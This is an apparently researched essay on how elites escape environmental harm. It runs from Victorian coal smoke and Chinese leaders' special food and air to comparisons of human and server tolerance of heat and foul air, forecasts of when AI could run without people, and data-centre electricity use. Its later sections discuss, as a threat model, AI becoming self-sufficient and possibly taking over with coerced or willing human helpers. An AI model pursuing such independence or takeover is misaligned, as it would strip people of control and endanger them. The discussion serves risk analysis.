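By the time Parliament restricted coal smoke in 1956, better-off families in English cities had been living upwind of it for generations. English winds blow mostly from the west and south-west, so factory smoke drifted over the eastern side of a town. *East-Side Story* (Heblich, Trew and Zylberberg, 2021) measured how much the smoke separated richer people from poorer ones in England's 70 largest urban areas.

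Nobody had measured Victorian air street by street, so researchers reconstructed it. They located more than 5,000 factory chimneys on detailed maps from 1880–1900. They estimated each chimney's smoke from the coal its industry burned per worker, then used a computer model of wind and terrain to calculate where the smoke went. Their figures for Manchester closely matched the soot that an official board collected there in 1915. About 2% of the neighbourhoods, mostly in Manchester, Oldham and Liverpool, had more sulphur dioxide in the air than modern Beijing at its peaks.

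In the 1881 census, the share of low-skilled workers among residents was 3.4 percentage points higher where smoke pollution was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between neighbourhoods). Pollution varied much more than that within Manchester, where it accounted for a gap of about 16 points in that share between the cleaner and dirtier districts.

Factory owners do not seem to have picked districts where people were already poor and so less able to object. Baptism records from around 1817, before factories burned much coal, show no link between low-skilled work and the later smoke. When the researchers rotated the wind in their model away from its real direction, the link in 1881 faded and then reversed. They also replaced the real chimneys with imaginary ones spaced along the waterways of 1827, since steam engines needed water for cooling. This removed the owners' choice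 of site from the calculation, and the estimate rose to about 9 points.

These families escaped only part of the harm. Outside London, most suburbs were within walking distance of work, so a clerk who moved a mile west still breathed some smoke. The researchers also counted clerks and skilled manual workers as high-skilled, so their figures describe a broad middle class as well as the elite. The figures show that people with money moved away from the smoke, but they don't show that moving made them less willing to support a law against it. Moving did expose the most influential people to less smoke, which may help explain why Parliament took so long to act.

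In 2011, more than 40 years after a second Clean Air Act had sharply cut coal burning, the neighbourhoods that had been smokiest still had more low-skilled workers. A difference in past pollution as large as Manchester's was associated with a difference of about 40% in house prices.

### Private safety and public neglect

In *Shopping our way to safety*, the American sociologist Andrew Szasz (2007) named this kind of escape "inverted quarantine", because healthy people isolate themselves from surroundings they believe are dangerous, whereas an ordinary quarantine isolates the sick to protect everyone else. *Shop Till You Drop?*, a review of the book in *The New Atlantis*, describes two of his main examples: the growth of suburbs and the American panic over nuclear fallout in 1961, when families considered building shelters in their gardens. Szasz also discusses what people buy to make their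 own water, food and air safer.

Szasz thought that these purchases caused "political anesthesia", in which people who feel safe lose interest in making the world safer for others. A family that filters its tap water, for example, has less reason to vote for a new water treatment plant. If most prosperous families do the same, those who cannot afford a filter lose their most influential allies. The middle-class voters who paid for Victorian sewers had no comparable product to buy.

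He also called the safety people buy an "imaginary refuge", because it protects them less well than they think. This complicates the argument, because the owner of a filter that does not work still has a stake in clean water, and buying the filter weakens public pressure only until the owner finds out. Good information about pollution could therefore restore some of that pressure.

It is also hard to show that buying protection makes people apathetic. Those who buy filters are often the people most worried about pollution, and they may also campaign against it. Researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they bought protection to see whether the purchase made them less concerned. The argument is most persuasive for the very rich, who can protect themselves well and whose support matters most to politicians.

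### Whether smog is democratic

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1986) took the opposite view in *Risk Society*, writing that poverty is hierarchic while smog is democratic. He argued that industrial societies, which had mainly fought over how to share wealth, would increasingly fight over how to share risks. Scambler (2018), in *Sociological Theorists*, explains what Beck called the boomerang effect, in which damage from pesticides or global warming in one part of the world spreads to all the others and eventually reaches everyone, including the people who profited from it.

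Beck accepted that the poor usually face more danger than the rich, but he argued that money buys less protection as hazards spread through the air and the food supply. Smog was a poor example, because the wind carried smoke towards the eastern districts of English cities and richer residents could live upwind. Greenhouse gases are a better example, because they mix through the whole atmosphere and nobody can live upwind of them. Even so, a rich household can buy air conditioning or move somewhere cooler.

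The economist James Boyce (2023) proposes that societies behave as if they added up everyone's gains and losses from a polluting activity but gave more weight to those of influential people. He calls this a power-weighted social decision rule. He predicts from it that pollution will fall mostly on people with little wealth or power, and that more unequal societies will do more environmental damage overall.

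To see how escape fits into his rule, suppose that a factory would earn its owners £100 and do £150 of harm, and that each pound counts double if it belongs to an owner.

| What happens to the owners | Owners' net gain | Gain after doubling | Neighbours' loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They live elsewhere and suffer none of the harm | £100 | £200 | £150 | The factory opens |
| They suffer £60 of the harm and cannot avoid it | £40 | £80 | £90 | The factory stays closed |
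| They pay £20 to avoid their £60 of harm | £80 | £160 | £90 | The factory opens |

If everyone's pounds counted equally, the factory would stay closed in all three cases. With the double weighting, the owners' exposure protects their neighbours only while escape is expensive. In this example, the factory opens if the owners can escape the harm for less than £55.

Boyce reports that a growing body of research supports both predictions. In Scientific American's *How Economic Inequality Harms the Environment*, he discusses the dispute at Standing Rock, where Native Americans opposed an oil pipeline that would cross the river upstream of their reservation. Planners had earlier rejected a route near Bismarck, North Dakota's capital, partly because of the risk to its water supply. By his account, the two sides were closely matched until Donald Trump's election in 2016 gave the pipeline's supporters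 the advantage.

Beck's and Boyce's claims are compatible if they describe different hazards. Boyce's rule fits a waste dump well, because a dump has to be near somebody but can easily be far from the people who choose its site. Beck's claim fits hazards that no boundary keeps out. Boyce's second prediction is harder to test than his first, because unequal societies also differ from equal ones in their wealth, industries and laws.

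### Special farms and clean air in Beijing

Chinese leaders have had a separate food supply since the early years of Communist rule. The *Los Angeles Times* article "In China, what you eat tells who you are" (2011) describes a fenced and guarded farm outside Beijing that grew organic vegetables for customs officials. Residents across the road had never been inside. An organic dairy near the Great Wall sold about two-thirds of its output to officials, state companies, embassies and international schools.

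China's *tegong*, or "special supply", system began as protection against shortages and poisoning. By 2011 it was protecting officials from contaminated food. In 2008, milk containing the industrial chemical melamine had killed six babies and made 300,000 people ill. Gao Zhiyong, who had worked for a state food company and written a book on the subject, told a newspaper that officials "don't really care what the common people eat" because their own families had a special supply. Cornucopia Institute's *Government outlet provides safe, special food for the nation's leaders* reports that many Chinese internet users were already angry in 2008 about a centre that supplied officials of vice-minister rank and above.

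China's top leaders also had access to clean air. The South China Morning Post's *Breath of fresh air for leaders* reported in 2011 that a manufacturer, the Broad Group, had installed at least 200 air purifiers in Zhongnanhai, the compound where they live and work. According to a dealer's website, the machines were everywhere, including the swimming pools and gyms. BLDGBLOG's *State of Air* (2011) quotes the company calling clean air for leaders "a blessing to the people". The figures came from a company advertising its products, so they may be exaggerated.

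China's leaders could filter their own air, but they still began a serious clean-up. In September 2013 the government ordered the region around Beijing to cut fine particles, the most dangerous part of smog, by 25% by 2017. Local governments closed or moved steelworks, replaced coal boilers with gas and tightened vehicle standards. According to the city's official figures, Beijing's average level of fine particles fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 58 in 2017 and about 30 in 2024. The 2024 level was a third of the 2013 level, but still about six times the maximum the World Health Organization recommends.

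The leaders may have acted partly to protect their own health. Air purifiers couldn't protect them outdoors, and their children and grandchildren lived in the same city. The government set a stricter air quality target for the Beijing region than for the regions around Shanghai and Guangzhou. But the Beijing region also had some of the worst air, so the target would make sense even if officials had thought only of the public.

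Public anger better explains the timing. The US embassy in Beijing was publishing hourly readings from its own monitor, and Chinese internet users were comparing them with what officials said, as The World's *amid smog special air filters chinese leaders* (2016) reports. News of the purifiers added to the anger. In January 2013, extreme smog covered much of northern China. A year later, according to ChinaFile, more than 170 cities had joined a scheme to publish air-quality readings in real time, which made it harder for local officials to hide bad air.

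Most city residents could not protect themselves as well as their leaders could. Sun's *Self-Protection Investment Exacerbates Air Pollution Exposure Inequality in Urban China* used records of internet purchases to show that households bought more masks and filters when pollution passed official alert levels. Richer people were more likely to buy filters, which cost much more than masks. The government's campaign for clean air grew alongside these sales, which suggests that private protection does not always make people too passive to demand clean air.

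The order of events does not prove that public anger caused the campaign. The new leadership that took office in late 2012 also wanted to modernise heavy industry. But the government clearly worried about resentment of official privileges. After a newspaper exposed the customs farm, the Central Propaganda Department banned further reporting on the subject.

The campaign also harmed people with little influence. In the winter of 2017, officials stopped some villages near Beijing from burning coal before enough gas had arrived, leaving families and schools without heating. This fits Boyce's rule, since the capital benefited most and poor villagers suffered some of the worst harm.

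China's leaders needed the public to work, pay taxes and accept their rule, so the public's exposure could put pressure on them even when their own exposure was low.

### A model in which the rich starve last

*Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)* (Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay, 2014) models elites' delayed exposure to harm. It adapts equations that ecologists use for wolves and rabbits, with people as the predator and nature as the prey. Unlike wolves, people in the model can store what they take, and a small elite controls the stores.

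The model follows four quantities: the number of commoners C, the number of elites E, nature N and stored wealth W. Only commoners work. In normal times, nature and wealth change each year as follows:

Harvest = d × C × N

Change in N = g × N × (Nmax − N) − harvest

Change in W = harvest − s × C − k × s × E

Here d measures how much each worker takes from nature, g is how fast nature regrows, and Nmax is its size when nobody harvests it. Each commoner consumes a subsistence ration s, and each member of the elite consumes k times as much. Both populations change through births and deaths, and the death rate rises when people have too little to eat.

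When stored wealth falls below a safe level, everyone's consumption drops by the same proportion. Commoners go hungry immediately because they had only just enough before. If elites normally consume 100 times as much as commoners (k = 100), they can lose 99% of their consumption before they reach subsistence. With the model's usual birth and death rates, the commoner population begins to shrink when wealth drops below two-thirds of the safe level. The elite population keeps growing until wealth drops below two-thirds of 1% of that level.

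In one scenario, commoners harvest at a rate they could sustain indefinitely on their own, but the society starts with one member of the elite for every 100,000 commoners. Nothing seems wrong for about 500 years. Then the growing elite drains the stores, the commoners starve, and the elite starves after them because nobody is left to bring in food. Nature recovers fully, but too late for anyone to use it. In another scenario, commoners harvest 15 times as intensively, and nature collapses too.

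Motesharrei and colleagues suggest that this "buffer of wealth" helps to explain why past elites seemed oblivious to approaching disaster. Those who opposed change could also point to a long period in which everything had gone well. The explanation is plausible, but the model cannot show whether feeling the harm sooner would have made elites consume less, because elites in the model never make decisions. They would keep consuming at the same rate even if they knew what was coming.

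Archaeologists and historians have raised stronger objections. Joseph Tainter, an anthropologist who studies collapse, said in Discover's *Judging the Merits of a Media-Hyped 'Collapse' Study* that there was no evidence that elite consumption had caused any ancient society to collapse. He also complained that the paper never defined collapse and grouped very different events under the term. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, objects to all theories that blame elites, because mismanagement and class conflict exist throughout a society's history and so cannot by themselves explain why it fell when it did.

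In their paper, Motesharrei and colleagues cited Easter Island as a society that destroyed its natural resources, but Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026), in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, write that researchers have disproved the story of a population collapse there in the 1600s. Early press coverage gave the paper undeserved authority by linking it to NASA. The agency had provided minor funding but denied sponsoring the study or endorsing its conclusions, according to McCray (2014), in *its the end of the world and i feel conflicted*.

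*Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies* (Akhavan and Yorke, 2019) later clarified the model's assumptions by proving that both groups must die out in any bounded model where the elite always grows at least as fast as the commoners and is still growing when the number of commoners levels off. No stable balance is possible because each time the number of commoners levels off, each commoner has more elites to feed. Badoual and colleagues note that if some elites become commoners, this relieves the workers and can prevent collapse.

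The proof also assumes that the elite cannot survive without food from the commoners. If robots did the harvesting, the harvest equation would no longer include the number of commoners, and an elite that owned the robots could go on eating after everyone else had starved. HANDY's elites suffer late, but the owners of such robots might not suffer at all as long as nature kept producing food.

### The price of getting away

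Past elites were most likely to act when escape was difficult or when they depended on people who could not escape. Members of Parliament approved London's sewers within weeks when they could not escape the smell of the Thames. Elites who could protect themselves with a house upwind or a private farm had much less personal reason to act. Their own exposure was therefore only a partial check on the harm they allowed, and it weakened as protection became cheaper.

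In Boyce's terms, machines that could work in foul air would escape the harm, as factory owners do by living elsewhere, but the machines could stay beside the factory.

The human owners of AI infrastructure would be partly protected from environmental harm. They could eat from their own protected farms, as Chinese officials did, and have robots make filters and sealed buildings cheaply. They could then tolerate smoke or poisoned rivers that earlier elites would have had to clean up or move away from. A global loss of oxygen or a large rise in temperature would be much harder to escape, because the owners would have to live permanently in a controlled environment.

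Such a refuge would last only as long as the machines maintaining it kept working for the people inside. If their purifiers failed, the leaders in Zhongnanhai could still open a window and breathe the bad air outside. Owners who had let the outside air become unbreathable would not have that option, and by then they might be unable to make the machines restore that air.

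## Measured limits of human bodies and of computing equipment

Machines could stay beside a smoking factory only if they kept working in the smoke, and whether they would can be partly measured. Physiologists have kept volunteers in hot chambers until their bodies could no longer cope with the heat, and engineers publish the temperatures and humidities at which servers run reliably. Each new generation of hardware can change the limits for machines, but those for humans will hardly move over the next century.

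### Heat and humidity

People in hot conditions cool themselves mainly by sweating, which works only if the sweat evaporates, so the heat they can tolerate depends on humidity as well as temperature. The wet-bulb temperature combines the two. It is the reading of a thermometer with a wet cloth around its bulb and air blowing past. Evaporation pulls this reading far below the ordinary air temperature in dry air, but the two temperatures are the same in saturated air, where nothing evaporates.

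In *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, Sherwood and Huber (2010) argued that people could not survive for long above a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. A resting body produces about 100 watts of heat, which flows outwards only if the skin is cooler than the core. The core stays near 37 °C, and the skin is normally at 35 °C or below. Above a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, even wet skin in a strong wind cannot lose heat. A 70 kg body that kept all 100 watts would warm by about 1.5 °C an hour and reach a fatal 43 °C in roughly four hours.

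This limit overestimates what people can usually tolerate, because it assumes a naked, soaked person resting in the shade in a gale. Sherwood and Huber found that wet-bulb temperatures still stayed below it, not exceeding 31 °C anywhere in the decade they studied, though weather stations have recorded a few brief readings above 35 °C. They calculated that global warming of about 7 °C would push some regions past the limit, and that 11–12 °C would push the places where most people now live past it.

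Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects*, tested that threshold on 24 volunteers aged 18 to 34. Each swallowed a capsule that transmitted their core temperature, then pedalled in a climate chamber with about the effort of everyday activities. After half an hour, the researchers raised either the temperature or the humidity every five minutes until the volunteer's core temperature, which had been steady, began to climb.

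In chamber tests in Pennsylvania, every volunteer's core temperature began to climb before the wet-bulb temperature reached 35 °C. In humid air at 36–40 °C, the climb began at an average wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6 °C. In hotter, drier air, it began at wet-bulb temperatures between 25.8 and 27.8 °C, because the volunteers absorbed more heat from the air but did not sweat more to compensate. The chamber had no sunshine and little air movement, and people used to a hotter climate than Pennsylvania's might do somewhat better.

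A rising core temperature is not yet fatal. *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation* (Meade, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such short steps reveal a real limit. The researchers first found the limit for each of 12 volunteers by raising the humidity, and the average was about 32.3 °C. Each volunteer then returned for two sessions of up to nine hours, one at about 33.7 °C and the other at about 30.9 °C.

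Many volunteers could not finish the hotter session, at 42 °C and 57% humidity, according to the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*. Their core temperatures were rising fast enough to lead to heatstroke within ten hours. In the cooler session, core temperature also kept rising, but so slowly that heatstroke would have taken more than a day. The limit is therefore gradual and depends on the length of exposure as well as the heat.

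Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues (2023), in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, modelled the air temperature at which six hours in the shade would kill a person through heatstroke. At 50% humidity, the limit was 43.3 °C for young adults and 42.1 °C for those over 65. At 10% humidity, it was 53.2 °C for young adults but 46.4 °C for those over 65, who sweat less. Under the simple 35 °C wet-bulb rule, the limit in air that dry would be above 60 °C.

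Many people die in much milder heat, often because their hearts fail. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that the 2003 European and 2010 Russian heatwaves killed people at wet-bulb temperatures below 28 °C. A climate can therefore become deadly for old or ill people long before it reaches the limits of a healthy 24-year-old.

### Oxygen and pressure

How well people breathe depends on the partial pressure of oxygen, which is oxygen's share of the total air pressure. It is about 21 kilopascals (kPa) at sea level and about 11 kPa in La Rinconada, a mining town about 5,100 metres up in the Peruvian Andes. Tens of thousands of people live there, although many have chronic mountain sickness. The partial pressure is about 7 kPa on the summit of Everest. A few acclimatised climbers have reached it without bottled oxygen, but someone straight from sea level would pass out there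 within minutes.

Too much oxygen is harmful as well. At a partial pressure above about 50 kPa, it damages the lungs over several days, and above about 160 kPa it can cause seizures. Total pressure matters less, provided that the partial pressure of oxygen is safe. Apollo astronauts breathed nearly pure oxygen at a third of an atmosphere, and commercial divers live for weeks at more than ten atmospheres on mixtures of helium and oxygen.

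Nitrogen makes up 78% of ordinary air and does no harm there, but a person who breathes nothing else passes out within seconds.

### Servers, coolant and chips

ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes the usual limits for computing equipment in *Thermal Guidelines for Data Processing Environments*, which divides air-cooled equipment into classes. Each class has a recommended temperature and humidity range, which is best for the equipment, and a wider allowable range in which the equipment should still work properly. TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines* places most data-centre hardware in classes A1 and A2.

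| Class | Typical equipment | Allowable air temperature | Highest allowable humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Most business servers and storage | 15–32 °C | 80% |
| A2 | Other data-centre servers | 10–35 °C | 80% |
| A3 | Workstations and personal computers | 5–40 °C | 85% |
| A4 | Workstations and personal computers | 5–45 °C | 90% |
| H1 | Densely packed air-cooled equipment | 15–25 °C | 80% |

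ASHRAE recommends 18–27 °C for equipment in classes A1 to A4, the same range NASA uses for a spacecraft cabin. Operating outside this range mainly raises costs. DCD's *The common misconceptions of using the ASHRAE thermal guidelines* describes the limits as a way to get adequate performance and reliability at a reasonable cost. ASHRAE estimates that servers fail about 1.8 times as often with intake air at 45 °C as at 20 °C.

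Upsite's *Major Changes to ASHRAE’s Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines* (2024) explains that ASHRAE added class H1 in 2021 for hardware so dense that it needs cooler air than ordinary servers. Dry air, however, is much less of a problem than operators had assumed. ASHRAE's *Data Centers, Telecommunications Facilities Handbook Chapter Updates* reports research showing that equipment can safely run at far lower humidity than had been normal for decades.

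The newest AI servers use liquid cooling, which lets them work in hotter surroundings. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia's latest trick for cooling its data center hardware is... hot water?*, coolant in Nvidia's Rubin systems can enter at up to 45 °C and leave at around 55 °C without slowing the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said data centres would therefore need no chillers, the machines that refrigerate the water, according to Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia*.

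Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers* (2026) argues that data centres would still need chillers even if their processors did not. Data centres also house equipment that needs cooler surroundings, and a simple radiator cannot cool the coolant to 45 °C when the outside air is hotter than that. Business Today's *Nvidia says its new liquid cooling system can reduce water and energy* (2026) reports that data centres in some climates may need chillers for about 1% of the year.

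Humidity has little effect on a radiator, so liquid-cooled servers can handle muggy weather better than people can. At 36 °C and 70% humidity, a young adult's core temperature would start to climb during light activity, but coolant at 45 °C could still lose heat to the air because it would be nine degrees warmer. In a dry desert at 50 °C, a healthy young person could survive for some hours by sweating, while a radiator would warm the coolant.

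The chips run hotter than the coolant. Most processors slow down or switch off near 100 °C, because hot silicon leaks current and wears out faster. NASA engineers have run silicon carbide circuits for over a year in air at 500 °C, and for 60 days in a chamber that reproduced the heat, pressure and corrosive gases on the surface of Venus. But the chips in the year-long test had only about 175 to 200 transistors each, while a leading AI processor has more than 200 billion, so no one can yet build an AI data centre that works at such temperatures.

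### The two sets of limits side by side

| | People | Computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Young adults survive six hours at about 43 °C in half-saturated air | Air at 15–32 °C for most servers, coolant at up to 45 °C for the newest |
| Humidity | In humid heat, cooling starts to fail at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C | About 8–80% for most servers, with no condensation |
| Oxygen | About 11–50 kPa for long stays | None, though fuel-burning generators need it |
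| Pressure | From a third of an atmosphere to more than ten, with suitable gas mixtures | Air-cooled servers work up to about 3,000 metres, and many bare chips work in a vacuum |
| Radiation | About 4 gray (a unit of absorbed dose) at once kills half of people without treatment | Many commercial chips survive 50 gray or more, but a single particle can corrupt data |
| Air chemistry | 0.1% carbon monoxide can kill within hours | Carbon monoxide is harmless, but sulphur gases, salt and damp dust cause corrosion |
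| Water | At least 2.5 litres a day to drink | Little or none with sealed cooling, but chip factories need large amounts |
| Food | About 3,000 kilocalories a day for an astronaut | None |

The clearest difference is that computers need no oxygen or food. The temperature ranges that people and computers tolerate overlap considerably. Thin air limits ordinary servers because it carries away less heat. Radiation is rarely a concern for people or chips on the ground, but it matters much more in orbit.

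### Servers in a tube of nitrogen

Microsoft's Project Natick tested servers in air that would kill a person. The project began after an employee who had served on a US Navy submarine proposed underwater data centres in 2013. Microsoft ran a small prototype off the US Pacific coast for 105 days in 2015. In June 2018 it lowered a full-size version to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, 36 metres down.

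This second data centre was a steel tube about 12 metres long. According to Microsoft, it held 864 standard servers in dry nitrogen at normal atmospheric pressure and drew 240 kilowatts. Seawater carried away the heat through heat exchangers, so cooling used no fresh water. Nobody could enter to make repairs, so operators switched off servers that failed. A barge hauled the tube up in July 2020.

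DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* gives slightly different numbers and adds the comparison group. Over 25 months, six of 855 servers failed under the sea (0.7%), compared with eight of 135 in an ordinary data centre on land (5.9%). The failure rate under the sea was about an eighth of the rate on land. If the true failure rates had been equal, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials.

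Microsoft's engineers thought the two main reasons were that nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and that nobody was there to jostle components while replacing broken ones. They had also expected the cold, stable temperature of the sea to help. The test could not show how much each factor mattered, because the servers at sea had all three advantages at once. To separate them, Microsoft could have filled a land data centre with nitrogen, for example, and sent in technicians with breathing equipment.

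Natick is still the best direct evidence that machines can do better in air that people cannot breathe. It does not support Landry's idea that machines would gain by changing the planet's atmosphere, because a sealed tube held the nitrogen. People designed and built the tube, and putting it in place and recovering it each took a full day of unusually calm seas.

Microsoft has since ended the project. Noelle Walsh, who ran the company's data centres, told DCD that the experiment had worked but that she was not building undersea data centres anywhere. Experts interviewed for ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* thought it had never been practical for businesses. Fewer breakdowns evidently did not make up for the difficulty of working under the sea. But a Chinese company, Highlander, later installed a commercial underwater data centre off the island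 of Hainan.

### Bad air, heatwaves and floods

Burning coal releases sulphur gases, which harm people and also react with the copper and silver in circuit boards, especially in humid air. The corrosion can spread across a board until it joins two wires and causes a short circuit. Operators check for it by leaving strips of copper and silver in the room and measuring how fast they corrode. ASHRAE recommends keeping humidity at or below 70% where the strips corrode slowly and 50% where they corrode quickly.

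The airborne substances that harm people only partly overlap with those that harm electronics. Carbon monoxide kills people without affecting circuits, and salty sea air, which people find pleasant, damages electronics. A city could therefore clean its air enough to protect its data centres while the air remained dangerous to its residents.

Heatwaves can stop data centres whose cooling systems were not built for them. On 19 July 2022, when the temperature in England passed 40 °C for the first time on record, cooling failures led Google and Oracle to shut down equipment in London. The heat also caused computers to fail at Guy's and St Thomas', a large London hospital trust, where doctors had to go back to paper records. Floods are another common danger. In 2012, Hurricane Sandy flooded the basements of data centres in Manhattan with seawater, disabling fuel pumps and taking several well-known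 websites offline.

A mild climate also makes cooling cheaper. According to industry estimates in Business Today, cooling energy costs fall by about 4% for each degree that operators can raise the temperature of their chilled water. Owners of data centres therefore have a financial interest in cool weather, but equipment that can run on hotter coolant and less water makes them less dependent on the weather and on the temperature and level of local rivers. Nvidia says that its 45 °C hot-water system could cut the water used for cooling to near zero in favourable climates.

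### Needs that engineering can turn into costs

Computers built with today's technology cannot run without electricity and some way to get rid of heat. Operators can avoid other requirements by spending money. Computers can run in a warm climate if a chiller cools them, and in polluted air if filters or a nitrogen-filled case keep corrosive gases away from the circuits. Chip factories can purify dirty water or recycle the water they have already used.

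The table's entries for computers are therefore mostly costs. Environmental damage would make machines more expensive to run, and their owners would protect air or water only as far as that was cheaper than sealing and filtering.

Engineering can also meet some human needs, at a cost. Submarine crews live for months in air that machines clean and refresh, and people already survive in very hot places with air conditioning. Sherwood and Huber doubted that air conditioning could protect most of humanity. They expected it to remain too expensive for billions of people, to trap its users indoors and to make any power cut life-threatening. It would not protect outdoor workers, most livestock or the rest of the living world.

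Food is the hardest human need to move indoors. A steel tube the size of a shipping container held 864 servers, but growing food for one person takes hundreds or thousands of square metres of cropland. People who could afford bedrooms with filtered air would still depend on fields that would cost far more to enclose.

Besides computers, AI infrastructure includes power lines, mines, solar panels and robots, which have to work outdoors. Solar panels produce less electricity as they heat up, and power lines can carry less in hot weather. Polluted air would corrode robots' joints and sensors, and a nitrogen-filled case is harder to use on a machine that has to move and grip. An automated industry might therefore have more reason than a data centre to keep the outdoor environment mild, though how much more is unclear. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, expects that machines operating without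 people might have to adapt to heat and pollution from their own industry.

### The work that people still do

Human labour is the largest input to AI infrastructure that machines cannot yet replace, so for now anything that killed most workers would also stop the infrastructure.

Software already handles many breakdowns in a data centre, but it does not replace broken processors. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on about 16,000 processors in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, and only three of them needed major human intervention. A manager at Microsoft described data centres "reliable enough not to need human touch" as a dream. Even the designers of Natick, Microsoft's underwater data centre project, planned to bring up each tube after about five years and fill it with new computers.

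Supplying electricity also requires people to repair lines after storms, run power stations, and extract and deliver fuel. Backup generators typically hold enough diesel to run for one to a few days. When Hurricane Sandy disabled the fuel pumps at one Manhattan data centre, staff and customers kept its generators running by carrying diesel up 17 flights of stairs.

Building new hardware takes the most varied work. People construct the buildings, mine the metals and the very pure quartz used to make silicon, and maintain the machines in chip factories. Much of their knowledge isn't written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation between Cotra and Lee, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production,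 because thousands of Taiwanese workers know which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong.

Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR guesses that AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Nobody has made a careful count. She would like researchers to map every step in producing AI, record what people and robots do at each one, and track how the number of essential workers changes.

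### When machines might manage alone

Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep running and making more copies of itself indefinitely after every person suddenly died. She thinks this might be possible within five years of January 2026 and is more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening.

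Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra believes humanoid robots are held back more by their intelligence than by their bodies, so better AI could make existing designs useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and lets a person judge how hard to grip. The human body also heals small injuries and can work for decades. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out cannot pay for itself.

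Lee supports his caution with the example of Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunches along pavements at walking pace. Six years before the conversation, they seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they have not. He adds that Waymo's driverless cars work, but it will take years to build enough of them to replace most taxis. Cotra responds that the incentive to automate is much stronger for chip factories than it was for lunch delivery, because demand for AI chips already exceeds what manufacturers can supply and automation could be very profitable.

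Cotra's forecast depends on how long humanoid robots last as much as on how many are made. If factories make 10,000 a year and double their output annually, they will make about 10 million a year after a decade and about 20 million in total. That total is roughly the number of workers in Cotra's guess, if one robot replaces one person. But if the average robot lasts only a year, no more than about 10 million would be working at the end of the decade.

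Lee also expects most companies to choose specialised machines that do 95–99% of a job and to hire people for the rest. These remaining tasks are scattered around the world, such as work at a particular mine in Chile or up a particular telephone pole. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such tasks, much as language models learned many kinds of mental work at once. She also considers a route without humanoid robots, in which very intelligent AI designs tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts this might be possible but thinks it could take decades to develop.

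Both forecasts are personal judgments about machines that nobody has built. Lee's examples show that physical technology often spreads slowly, but they predate the highly capable general AI that Cotra expects. Her case would be stronger if robots quickly gained better hands and longer working lives, and if they began to replace workers throughout chip production, including in odd jobs. Faster progress in software alone would do less to answer Lee's argument, since he already thinks AI might be intelligent enough within ten years.

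People could also lose much of their protection before machines became fully self-sufficient. Lee thinks AI might be able to run a society through workers wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything. He expects such a society to need tens of millions of workers, and he hopes they would refuse. Cotra points out that if AI systems needed only thousands or hundreds of workers, they might be able to take over with coerced or willing helpers.

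Machines that depended on more workers would also have to keep more of the environment livable. Tens of millions of miners, electricians and technicians, and the farmers who feed them, need tolerable conditions across much of the world, but a thousand technicians could live in sealed buildings on stored or factory-grown food.

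## Electricity, water and land taken by data centres today

The owners of AI infrastructure buy electricity, water and land in the same markets as everyone else. Their purchases are the best available test of Korinek's models, in which people and machines bid for inputs in fixed supply. The figures cover all data centres, including those that handle email, banking and films. Data centres built mainly for AI used less than a third of the electricity used by all data centres in 2025, but their share is growing quickly.

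### A small share of the world's electricity and a large share of Ireland's

The IEA reports that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Total electricity demand grew by only 3%, according to the IET, a British engineering institution.

| Place | Year | Data centre use (terawatt-hours, TWh) | Share of all electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2025 | 485 | A little over 1.5% |
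| United States | 2024 | 192 | 4.7% |
| Virginia | 2023 | About 34 | About 26% |
| Ireland | 2025 | 7.7 | 23% |

Ireland has the best record of how much electricity data centres use, because its Central Statistics Office (CSO) works from meter readings. Data centres used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 23% in 2025, when homes used 28%. Total consumption rose by 34% over the decade, and data centres accounted for about three-quarters of the increase. All other customers together used 8% more.

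Northern Virginia has 13% of the world's reported data centre capacity, according to JLARC, the research body of the state's legislature. CleanTechnica's *Commercial Electricity Sales Have Soared in Virginia, Driven by Data Centers* (2026) reports that commercial customers in the state bought nearly 30 TWh more in 2025 than in 2019, an increase almost four times what all of Ireland's data centres use. Data centres were the main cause, though electric cars and electric heating also contributed. Virginia Business' *More data centers equal more electricity demand* (2026) reports that yearly growth in the state's electricity demand has gone from a projected 1% five years ago to 5–6%.

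### Forecasts to 2030 and how earlier ones fared

The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. For the United States, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with a range from 521 to 843 TWh (*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, 2026).

Both organisations estimate electricity use by counting machines. Berkeley Lab starts with market researchers' estimates of how many servers manufacturers have shipped and will ship, and assumes that an AI server lasts about five years. It multiplies the number of servers of each type in use by their average power, then adds the power used by storage, networking and cooling.

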